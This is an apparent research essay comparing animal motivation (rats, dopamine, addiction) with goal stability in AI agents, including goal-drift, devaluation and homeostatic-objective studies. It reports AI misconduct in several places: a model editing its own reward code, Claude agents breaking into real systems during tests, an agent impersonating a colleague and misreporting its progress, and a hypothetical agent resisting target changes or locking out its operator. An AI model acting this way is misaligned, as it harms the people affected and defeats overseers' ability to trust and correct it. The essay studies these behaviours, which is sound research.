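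Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, report that the same holds for warmth, sex and the effects of drugs. They also describe evidence that food-deprived young rats didn't search for food unless they had previously eaten while deprived. This complicates a simple version of the view that goals come from needs, because an animal can have a need and know how to meet it without the need yet having much influence on what it does.

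This ignorance doesn't last long once the food is available again. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes work by Balleine in which full rats stopped pressing after a few trials when pressing produced food.

### Why cues and actions differ

Burton and Balleine explain the difference by proposing two kinds of learning. In the first, cues connect directly to the brain systems for hunger, thirst and other needs, so a change in the body immediately changes how the animal responds to a cue. In the second, the animal learns the value of an action's outcome from the emotion it felt when it consumed that outcome. A rat that has eaten pellets only when hungry remembers them only as very good.

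The LessWrong essay gives more weight to time and distraction. In the salt experiment, the solution arrived as the lever withdrew. In the experiments on actions, a rat had to press a lever, walk to the food dish and push open a flap before eating. Perhaps a rat's bodily state affects what it expects to happen immediately much more than what it expects a few steps later.

Balleine's original study provides good evidence that incentive learning matters more for actions further from the food. Rats trained when hungry and tested when full pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Opening the flap is also an action, yet it followed the rats' current state without any incentive learning. The smell of food near the flap might explain this result, but a later experiment examined the order of actions more systematically and found the same pattern.

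Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to find more watermelon. He began to feel sick only when he got close enough to see the melons, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

Zhang and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect such an effect of distance, at least for cues. In its full form, κ changes only the immediate reward, and the model adds the ordinary discounted value of whatever comes next. A change in bodily state therefore affects the last cue before a reward much more than it affects earlier cues.

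A need can also make an animal act without making it choose the right action. The essay describes a 1983 experiment in which Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats salt water and plain water. Some rats had to press a lever for the salt water but got the plain water without pressing, and for the others this was reversed. The researchers later made the rats crave salt and disconnected the lever. The craving made the rats press more, but both groups pressed equally often, even though pressing had produced salt water for only one of them. The essay suggests that the cage had become a cue for salt, and that the lever was an obvious thing to try.

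### Habits and cues that outlast their rewards

After very long training, an animal can keep pressing a lever even when it has good reason to know that the food is no longer worth having. The usual explanation is that repetition has connected the sight of the lever directly to pressing, so the animal can press without thinking about the food. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes a possible mechanism in mice that were learning which action went with which sound. Dopamine in one part of the striatum signalled the difference between the movement a mouse made and the movement it was expected to make. This signal strengthened whatever pairing of sound and action the mouse kept repeating, whether or not the action was valuable. The signal on its own couldn't teach the mice to seek rewards, but it helped stabilize what they had learned from rewards.

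Habits still respond to bodily states. According to Burton and Balleine, hunger affects them directly, much as Hull thought. So an animal acting from habit may press harder when hungry but fail to notice that the food has become worthless, while an animal pursuing a goal may take the food's value into account but misjudge it in a new bodily state.

Dayan and Berridge suggest another reason why long training might make an animal insensitive to devaluation. The animal may come to expect "something tasty" instead of watermelon in particular. Learning that watermelon is bad would then do little to reduce its interest. If so, the animal still has a goal, but a less precise one than the experimenter has in mind.

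A cue can also become a goal in itself. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before a sugar solution. The researchers then paired the sugar with a chemical that made the rats ill. Afterwards the rats still pressed a lever that only presented the cue. The sugar had made the cue attractive, but the cue's appeal no longer depended on the sugar's. This could be one way for goals to outlast the needs that produced them.

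Animals differ in how strongly cues attract them. When a lever appears just before food arrives in a dish, some rats, called *sign-trackers*, go to the lever and nibble it. Others, called *goal-trackers*, go to the dish and wait. Both groups have learned that food follows the lever, but the lever itself attracts the sign-trackers much more. In the salt experiment, rats of both types became attracted to the salt lever when they were short of sodium.

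### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction starts from the finding that repeated use of a drug can make dopamine systems respond more strongly to it. They call this *sensitization*, and it can last for months or years after someone stops taking the drug. Since dopamine produces wanting and not liking, a sensitized person should want the drug more and more without enjoying it more. A cue for the drug, such as a place where they used to take it, can then cause a sudden craving. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the person's κ for drug cues has become too high and stays high whatever their body needs.

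The older explanation is that people keep taking drugs to avoid the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal is over, and drugs such as cocaine can be very addictive while causing fairly mild withdrawal. They also think withdrawal can increase wanting, so the two explanations overlap. Neither applies to everyone who takes drugs, since only about 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

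Addiction also shows that a goal can persist without serving a person's bodily needs or considered wishes. An addicted person may pursue a drug for years, in many situations and despite serious harm, while sincerely wishing to stop. By the usual criteria, getting the drug is a very stable goal.

### The dispute over dopamine

In the rival account, dopamine signals reward prediction errors, which animals use to learn. When a reward is better than expected, a burst of dopamine raises the stored value of whatever came before it. As an animal learns that a cue predicts a reward, the burst moves from the reward to the cue.

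*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* argues that sign-trackers and goal-trackers are a problem for this account. Both learn that the lever predicts food, so the dopamine burst should move to the lever in both. It moves in sign-trackers, but in goal-trackers it stays with the food. Blocking dopamine, or silencing dopamine neurons while the lever is present, prevents rats from becoming sign-trackers without preventing goal-tracking. This is what we would expect if dopamine made the lever attractive but wasn't necessary for learning that it predicts food.

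Other recent experiments favour prediction errors. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes thirsty mice that learned to expect water after a certain smell. The researchers silenced part of the nucleus accumbens, which they thought supplied the dopamine neurons with the prediction. The neurons then responded much more to the expected water and less to the smell, while their response to unexpected water stayed the same. Without the prediction, the neurons seem to have responded to expected water as if it were unexpected. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* describes mice choosing between two options whose hidden state changed at random. Dopamine release matched the prediction errors of a model that kept updating its estimate of that state.

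In a third, more recent account, an animal learns by looking back from each reward to what came before it, instead of looking forward from each cue. In support of this account, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the previous one. If rewards come half as often, mice learn about twice as much from each one, so extra repetitions in the same period add little.

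Qian and colleagues tested the forward account against the backward one by giving mice extra rewards, which weakened the connection between a cue and its reward. The connection weakened more when the extra rewards came unannounced than when a second cue came before them. The researchers took this as evidence that animals look forward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the mice may have treated the two cues as similar. If so, each announced reward would still have followed a familiar kind of cue, and looking back from that reward would have preserved the original connection.

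Some of these accounts may explain different functions of dopamine, which seems likely to have several. The habit experiment found one dopamine signal for rewards and another for movements, in different parts of the striatum. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* found that dopamine also helps animals learn about events that bring no reward.

The connection between dopamine and salt is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although silencing the region reduced their motivation for it. Robinson and Berridge measured activity in dopamine regions during the salt experiment but didn't block it. Their account of the brain mechanism could therefore be partly wrong, but the behaviour would still show that a bodily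 state can instantly change the value of a cue.

### Goals that depend on circumstances

The rats avoided the salt lever on one test day and nibbled it two days later. Their goal had in one sense reversed, but they had been disposed all along to approach cues for salt when they needed sodium. A rat that approached salt regardless of its bodily state would look more single-minded but be less healthy. To tell whether an animal's goal is stable, we therefore have to compare its behaviour in similar states and contexts, or know how the goal is supposed to vary with them.

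*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, makes a similar claim about people and trained neural networks. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that past reward has strengthened and that particular circumstances activate. For example, a toddler who has enjoyed juice may develop a shard that favours reaching for a juice carton when the toddler sees one. A person has many shards, which support different plans, and what the person does depends on which are active. This fits Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained with reward need not want reward itself.

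The animal evidence supports this view's claim about context. But the rats had never received a reward for approaching the salt lever, so past rewards can't fully explain why they did. The LessWrong essay proposes that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond differently to the expectation of salt when the body is short of sodium. A language model has no such circuit, but it can change course when someone tells it that the situation has changed, whereas a rat may have to taste the food first.

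One objection to shard theory is that it can explain too much. If an agent behaves inconsistently, we can always suppose that another shard was active, just as supporters of Hull could add a new drive for each new behaviour. Its proponents need to specify in advance which shards an agent has and what activates them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also objects that a capable agent would reflect on its conflicting motives and try to reconcile them, and might end up with values quite unlike the shards it started with.

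*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner et al., 2023) tested this idea on a small network that had learned to guide a mouse through computer mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to where the two routes separated. The researchers found eleven network channels that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly redirect the mouse by changing them. This fits the idea of two motives whose influence depends on context, although a small maze-solving network is weak evidence about large language models.

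Turner's claim about reward has critics too. Some learning systems plan by predicting how much reward each action will bring, as the simulated bird did when it searched for worms, and these systems can naturally be described as aiming at reward. A language model could also learn from its training text what reward is and decide to pursue it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model edited this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the training in cheating never did. Training can therefore produce an agent that tampers with its reward, as Turner had allowed, but this model rarely did so even after training that encouraged similar behaviour.

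## Do AI agents trained without needs keep stable goals?

The three views imply different things about an agent without bodily needs. If goals depend on such needs, the agent either has no goals (the strong form of the view) or has borrowed ones that a new prompt or a long conversation can easily displace (the weak form). If suitable rewards are enough, the agent should keep the goals that training rewarded it for keeping, and better training should make it steadier. If motives come from cues and past rewards together, the agent should shift toward something else that training rewarded when it encounters cues for it, so the direction of the shift should be predictable.

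An agent that sometimes drops its task is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, we have to look at what makes it drop the task and whether agents have become steadier without anyone giving them a need.

### Over time

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models run a simulated investment fund with an instructed goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each turn covered one quarter, and the agent could look up companies and buy or sell shares. News stories and emails from investors pressed it to maximise profit instead, but never told it to change its goal. The drift score is the share of the budget that this pressure diverted from companies that fit the instructed goal. An agent that invests 80% of its money in such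 companies when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

All four models, released in 2024, drifted to some degree. When the instructions stated the goal only briefly, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Adding a few sentences stressing that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. This fits the weak form of the needs view, because an animal's hunger doesn't depend on how an instruction is worded.

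In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones.

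Arike and colleagues then tested why a longer first phase caused more drift. They replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared, so length alone wasn't the cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier turns with random text, drift grew with the number of such turns. The agents seem to have been copying what they had done before, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

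Copying its own earlier actions can also make an agent look steadier than it is. An agent that buys low-emission shares in the first quarter and then repeats that choice will seem to resist 30 quarters of pressure, but its behaviour will be closer to a habit than to a goal. The version with a switch is a better test of a goal because the agent has to stop repeating its earlier actions.

Newer models keep their goals much better under simple pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to several models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor lapses, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. The newer models have no more bodily needs than GPT-4o mini, so something else must have made them steadier, but they differ from it in too many ways to say what.

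The models were less steady when they took over from one that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 quarters and drifted, and then another model took over with the same instructions and the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, even when it reasoned at length before acting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to maximising profit. In a simulated emergency room, where the instructions were to put insured patients first, most models recovered from a similar handover, so the effect of a bad record depends a good deal on the task.

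Thirty quarters of share trading is also a short job by current standards. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. An agent that stopped pursuing the task after the first hour's worth of work would fail, so the result is good evidence of persistence. But these tasks have checkable answers and are designed to measure ability, so they provide weaker evidence about what happens when something pulls the agent towards a different goal.

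### What agents drift towards

Arike and colleagues noticed that a blunt demand to abandon the goal had less effect than an email explaining that the fund could help pensioners by abandoning it. Developers train these models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the most effective messages appealed to those aims.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this more directly. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and told them to put one value ahead of another. For example, the agent had to make a payment service run faster by trusting a stored login instead of checking it again each time. The code contained comments, written as if by colleagues or auditors, in favour of the opposing value. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs to improve security. It showed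 little drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy when instructed to pass on raw user data, but not away from it when instructed to protect it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, and told the user it was exporting records without removing people's names and details. Saebo and colleagues suggest its safety training may have been weaker.

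These agents drifted towards particular values, which depended on the model. If borrowed goals were merely fragile, drift should be about as likely in either direction. The third view predicts this directional drift, with a comment about security acting as the cue. GPT-5 mini's goal was unstable in one sense, since it abandoned its instruction, but it also had a fairly steady preference for secure code that the instruction suppressed for a while. A careful engineer who read the same warnings might also have stopped following the instruction. The experiment covers only three pairs of values, all related to safety, so we don't know whether agents drift in the same way when choosing between, say, readable code and fast code.

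### Across situations

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Such an agent may have a stable goal, but counting only the coins it collects would not reveal that goal.

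Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how stable such goals are. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a different object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs.

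Nothing in the training required an agent to choose consistently among objects it had never seen. To check whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If a ring scores 2, a cross 1 and a diamond 0, the agent should choose the ring over the cross about 73% of the time and over the diamond about 88% of the time. An agent that preferred rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings couldn't have scores like this. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would favour in the rest. The predictions were right nearly 90% of the time.

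The agents also continued to value what they were rewarded for in their first round of training, even after a second round that didn't reward it. If the objects in the two rounds shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more but learned less about the new object's shape. Animals show a similar effect, called blocking: a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce an agent with quite different preferences.

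These agents are small networks in simple mazes, but they have consistent preferences and keep them through further training, despite having no needs and no reward for being consistent. This supports the second view but also qualifies it, because the agents kept values that the latest reward no longer supported.

The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a score to each outcome, much as Brown and Young did with objects. The scores fitted the choices better in larger models. But this method forces the model to choose even if it has no preference, and a consistent way of breaking ties can look like a value. The choices are also only stated, not acted on. Saebo and colleagues summarise other studies as finding that models seem to share some core values but follow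 them inconsistently across contexts.

Developers try to make a model's values hold across situations by training its character. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that some of this training carries over to quite different tasks. When they trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, the models' own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also improved the test result, but not the models' behaviour in separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

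A rat's thirst persists from maze to maze, but a rat that becomes hungry doesn't apply what it knows about a food until it has eaten that food while hungry. Since even animals' goals depend partly on context, a language model's character that appears only in some conversations may be a better substitute for a need than it seems. Ward suggests being more willing to call a system an agent if it adapts robustly towards coherent goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, the maze agents are coherent but work in a narrow range of environments, while language models work in a huge range but are less coherent.

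### Under distraction and obstruction

When an agent fails after a setback, it may have lost interest in the goal (so to speak) or may simply lack the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing an agent's result with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

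In one task from Everitt and colleagues, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings vary slightly each time. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the agent measures well enough to reach 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choices. To estimate the achievable height, Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only job.

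Models often measured carefully in that simple test but took too few measurements when they had a tower to build. In a harder task, the researchers replaced a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. In another test, the tower fell partway through, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. Results broadly agreed across the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities, but most of the other models fell short, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. All of these models are at least a year and a half old, so the scores are out of date, but the formula would work just as well for newer ones.

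More recent agents have shown the opposite fault. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions.

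These models had no bodily stake in the tests, and their goals came entirely from people. On the weak form of the needs view, such goals should be easy to interrupt, but these were too hard to interrupt. Four incidents are too few to show how often this happens, and the models may have continued more because they trusted a false instruction than because they "cared" about the task. Still, the incidents show that an agent can keep pursuing a goal people gave it even when it has good reason to stop.

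An agent can also persist after it has lost any real chance of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This agent would score very well on a measure of persistence that only counted turns. But having a goal requires an agent to adjust its actions when they aren't working, and this one never checked whether it had written to the right person.

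Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse the records of 95 failed runs like this one. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that the agent was mistaken before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They studied only failed runs, so successful runs may look very different. Even so, it appears common for an agent to keep its goal but fail because it doesn't notice that its plan has gone wrong.

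### Where the persistence lies

A language model keeps no information from one call to the next unless the harness passes it on. An agent's goal at its two-hundredth step must come from the model's weights, the model's input text, or the harness, which determines what that text contains.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a simple test called a fresh start, in which we begin a new conversation and carry nothing over. Anything that depended on the earlier text disappears, while anything in the weights stays. An agent that has spent 30 quarters cutting emissions will no longer try to cut them after a fresh start unless someone tells it to. GPT-5 mini's preference for secure code should remain, since it went against the experimenters' instruction. If the harness has saved a goal in a file that the agent reads every time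 it starts, we have to remove that file too.

The text matters even over short periods. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had agents plan a household task in a text game, then compared the network's internal activity with and without the plan in its text, keeping all the actions the same. In the larger of two models, the difference at the second action after the plan was about a quarter of the difference at the first. By then the text also contained the first action, which may have carried much of the same information, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the plan had stopped mattering.

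Deleting part of an agent's record of what it has done can change its behaviour a lot. *DeLoop* (2026) studies agents that get stuck repeating an action. At 150 points where this had happened, Qwen3-8B, a small model, repeated the action 15% of the time when its text still showed that it had already done it, and 43% of the time when the researchers deleted that record. A rat that forgot it had just drunk would still be less thirsty, so it would have less reason to drink again.

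*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a single coding session routinely runs to millions of tokens and that models perform worse as their text gets longer. Harnesses therefore have to replace old text with summaries, a step known as compaction. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that compaction can silently remove constraints the agent was supposed to obey. When an agent seems to have changed its goal, the cause may sometimes be a summary that omitted the goal.

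Harnesses can also supply persistence that the model lacks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce a set number of valid items, but the agents often stopped early or submitted the same item twice. On one group of tasks, agents never finished with an ordinary harness, but finished 25–50% of the time when the harness kept a list of the remaining work. The list works rather like a deficit that the harness measures for the agent. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. The software repeatedly set the agent going again, and the agent asked a person for help about two dozen times.

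Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further and treat an agent's coherence over a long task as a property of the harness, not the model. They note that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a programming test with one harness and 55.4% with another, while six leading models using the first harness scored within 5 percentage points of each other. But these figures measure task success, not whether an agent keeps its goal. In the investment experiments, some models drifted badly and others hardly at all, even though they faced the same pressures in the same simulation, so the model must also affect how well an agent keeps its goal.

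Suppose an agent works on a research project for a month because a program shows it the objective every morning. This shows that the model and the program together can pursue a goal for a month, but not that the model would work on the project without the program. *Position* (2025) makes the same point about conversations, where an agent's apparent continuity depends on how someone selects and summarises what came before. To learn about the model's own goals, researchers should therefore look mainly at what persists after a fresh start, such as the maze agents' preferences or the coding agents' tendency to favour security.

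A goal stored outside the network isn't necessarily less real. A rat's water shortage is in its blood, and its brain keeps receiving signals about it, somewhat as a model keeps receiving its instruction. But the model's goal is easier to remove. An operator can delete an instruction in a second, while a rat's water shortage ordinarily ends only when the rat gets water.

An agent's goal may be stored in its weights or in a text file. If the agent keeps attacking a computer system for days, the difference may matter little to the system's owner, but whoever has to stop the agent needs to know whether to edit the file or retrain the model.

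### Could a model take a devaluation test?

If a tendency survives a fresh start, it is in the weights, but it could still be a habit rather than a goal. In animals, researchers would settle this with outcome devaluation, in which they make the food worthless and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

Schulz and Scheuber describe how to run a devaluation test on a language-model agent. The experimenter first uses rewards to train two identical copies of the agent to give certain responses to certain cues, one copy briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter then devalues one outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Finally, the agent sees the cues again without feedback. As with rats, a goal-directed agent should stop giving the response that led to the worthless outcome. If only the copy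 with longer training continues, that would suggest a habit that grew with repetition.

Schulz and Scheuber propose the experiment but haven't run it. A language model was probably trained on text about devaluation experiments and habits, so it may behave as that text would lead us to expect. They suggest comparing it with a third copy that is given a description of the experiment's training but doesn't go through it. If that copy behaves the same way, the result is weak evidence about what the experiment's training did. They also warn that a network can solve such a simple task in many ways, so they would rather disable the part of the network that connects cues to responses, if anyone can find it, and see what changes.

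Menon and colleagues ran a similar test by changing a model's instructions. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions so that the goal was to cut emissions and profit no longer mattered. GPT and Gemini models changed course at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, like a rat that returns to where the water used to be. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched.

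This is useful evidence because the steadier models on this test acted out of something like habit, while the models that gave up their old goal tracked the goal they were supposed to have. But the models were given a new instruction about what to do, so the test didn't show whether a goal from training would respond to a change in an outcome's value.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, changed the reward values but not the instructions. They showed models their earlier attempts at a programming problem, each with a score, and asked for another attempt. Seeing earlier attempts often helped, but it hardly mattered whether the scores were true, random, missing or reversed so that the worst program looked best. In one comparison, the models saw identical attempts with different scores. Across six models and 360 cases, earlier attempts with true scores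 helped in 147, and true scores did better than both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those.

One model also copied earlier programs when it could see them. Even with no scores attached, 34% of its programs matched one in the set, compared with 16% when it saw no earlier attempts. Adding true scores made it copy the best program somewhat more and the worst somewhat less, but this effect was only about 14% as large as the effect of seeing the program at all.

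This result is probably weaker evidence than a failed devaluation test, in which the model would repeat its actions whatever they earned, because a reversed score doesn't make a working program worthless. The task was still to write a correct program, and a model that can read code has good reason to ignore a score that is plainly wrong. Kwon and colleagues also used a strict comparison, counting the scores as making no difference if a model solved a problem equally well with true and random scores.

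The result probably shows less than that, because a reversed score doesn't make a working program worthless. The instructions were still to write a correct program, and a model that can read code has good reason to ignore a plainly wrong score. The comparison was also strict, since Kwon and colleagues counted the scores as making no difference if a model solved a problem equally well with true and random scores.

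Two other tests come close to a devaluation test. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) changes the fact that should decide an agent's action and checks that the action changes with it but not with irrelevant details. The two-step task, which *CogBench* (2024) uses with language models, tests for planning. Each first choice usually leads to one place but sometimes to another. If the agent finds treasure in the less usual place, a learner that repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while a planner will switch to the choice that usually leads there. Schulz and Scheuber mention that even GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task. Both tests can show that a model is able to take outcomes into account, but a rat with a strong habit has that ability too. A devaluation test would show whether the model uses that ability for the things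 it was trained to pursue.

### The strong and weak claims

The strong claim that agents without needs cannot keep stable goals fails as a prediction about behaviour. Such agents have kept to a goal through years of simulated pressure, finished jobs that would take a person days, and carried preferences from one round of training into the next. A stricter definition of a goal could still exclude all of these cases, but we could not decide whether to adopt that definition by measuring how far agents drift from their goals.

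The weak claim is right that these goals are borrowed from instructions, training data and developers, and that some are easy to displace. An assigned goal normally disappears with the text that contains it, and a few pages of another model's bad decisions can be enough to make a capable model drift from its goal. But being borrowed doesn't explain this fragility very well. GPT-5.1 kept its goal in the investment test, even though that goal was just as borrowed as GPT-4o mini's. Goals from training were also borrowed, yet they sometimes overrode an explicit instruction.

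A narrower claim remains, that a need would make an agent's goals steadier than training and good software can. None of these experiments tests it, because none compares two agents that are identical except that only one has a need.

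## Does a bounded objective limit what an agent will do? The argument

An agent that keeps its goal can still do harm by pursuing it too far. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems were still pursuing their tasks. A thirsty animal drinks about as much as it needs and then does something else. Perhaps artificial agents would behave more moderately if their objectives, like thirst, had a limit.

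### A target for every objective

Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) argue in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that bounded objectives would limit what an agent does. (Three Laws is the name of a forum account.) They contrast living things, for which too much of a good thing can be as dangerous as too little, with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices everything else to make more paperclips.

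In their proposal, an agent has several objectives, each with a target, and its reward is

reward = −[w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

where each w is a weight that reflects how important the objective is. The bracket works like the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning, except that the agent loses reward for being off target instead of gaining reward for getting closer.

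Suppose an agent looks after someone's food and water, with a target of 10 units for each and equal weights. If the reward were the total amount, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. The formula instead gives a penalty of 100 for the extra food and 100 for the missing water. Squaring also favors reducing the larger shortage first. If the person is 6 units short of food and 2 short of water, the penalty is 40. One more unit of food reduces it to 29, while one more unit of water reduces it only to 37.

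When everything is on target, the penalty is zero and the agent can't do any better, so Pihlakas and Three Laws expect it to rest. If someone asks for 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and doesn't look for tiny improvements.

They also expect the agent to accept correction. A maximiser may resist being shut down because it could no longer pursue its goal. A homeostatic agent would assume that its targets can change, so it would have less reason to plan far ahead. Once it was on target, it would have no strong incentive to stop people from setting new targets.

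But this doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose the agent has made its 100 paperclips and the operator is about to raise the target to 200. Under the current target, a future with 200 paperclips has a penalty of 100², or 10,000, so an agent that looks ahead would want to prevent the change. The designers could have it judge each future by the target that would apply at that time, but it might then try to talk the operator into an easier target. Pihlakas and Three Laws say that a good agent should neither resist changes nor bring them about, and that the details still need work.

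An agent pursues *instrumental* goals, such as money or protection against future risks, because they help with something else, and these goals have no natural limit. For them, Pihlakas and Three Laws borrow diminishing returns from economics. If the value of money is its natural logarithm, every doubling adds about 0.69, whether the agent starts with a thousand dollars or a million. The agent always gains from more money, but money becomes a weak motive compared with a squared penalty. Having a million times as much money adds about 13.8, which is only enough to offset the squared penalty for a deviation of 3.7 units in a variable with a weight of 1.

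Pihlakas acknowledges several risks. Designers may choose the wrong set points, and an agent trying to reach an impossible target could damage things that were fine. Outsiders could manipulate the agent by pushing one of its variables far out of range, or by exploiting its willingness to cooperate. Agents that stop at "enough" might lose out to maximisers, which have more reason to gather power.

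A need can also be bounded at any one time but unbounded over a longer period. Pihlakas and Three Laws give the example of novelty, which a person can have enough of today and want again tomorrow. Similarly, a household might want only 50 litres of water a day, but the total it uses grows without limit over the years.

### Paying for a steady level

Imagine an agent that has to keep a water tank at exactly 50 litres. Every day, rain and evaporation move the level up or down at random before the agent can correct it. The changes average zero, with a standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) of 3 litres. The expected squared deviation is then 3², so the agent loses 9 units of reward a day. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total expected loss is

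9 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 9 / (1 − 0.99) = 900

If the agent could build a perfect cover for the tank, it would gain by accepting a loss of up to 900 elsewhere in its objective to do so. For example, it would let another variable of equal weight go up to 30 units off target for a day.

The table shows how much the agent would still lose with covers of different quality:

| Typical daily disturbance | Loss per day | Discounted total |
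|---|---|---|
| 3 litres (no cover) | 9 | 900 |
| 1 litre | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 litres | 0.01 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A fairly crude cover that reduces the disturbance to 1 litre is worth 800 units of reward, while going from 0.1 litres to none is worth only 1. So the objective limits how much the agent will give up to make the tank steadier. But it doesn't limit actions that don't require the agent to give up anything. If buying up the neighbouring land or locking the operator out would make the tank slightly steadier, and none of the agent's objectives counts against this, we should expect the agent to do it even for the last unit of reward.

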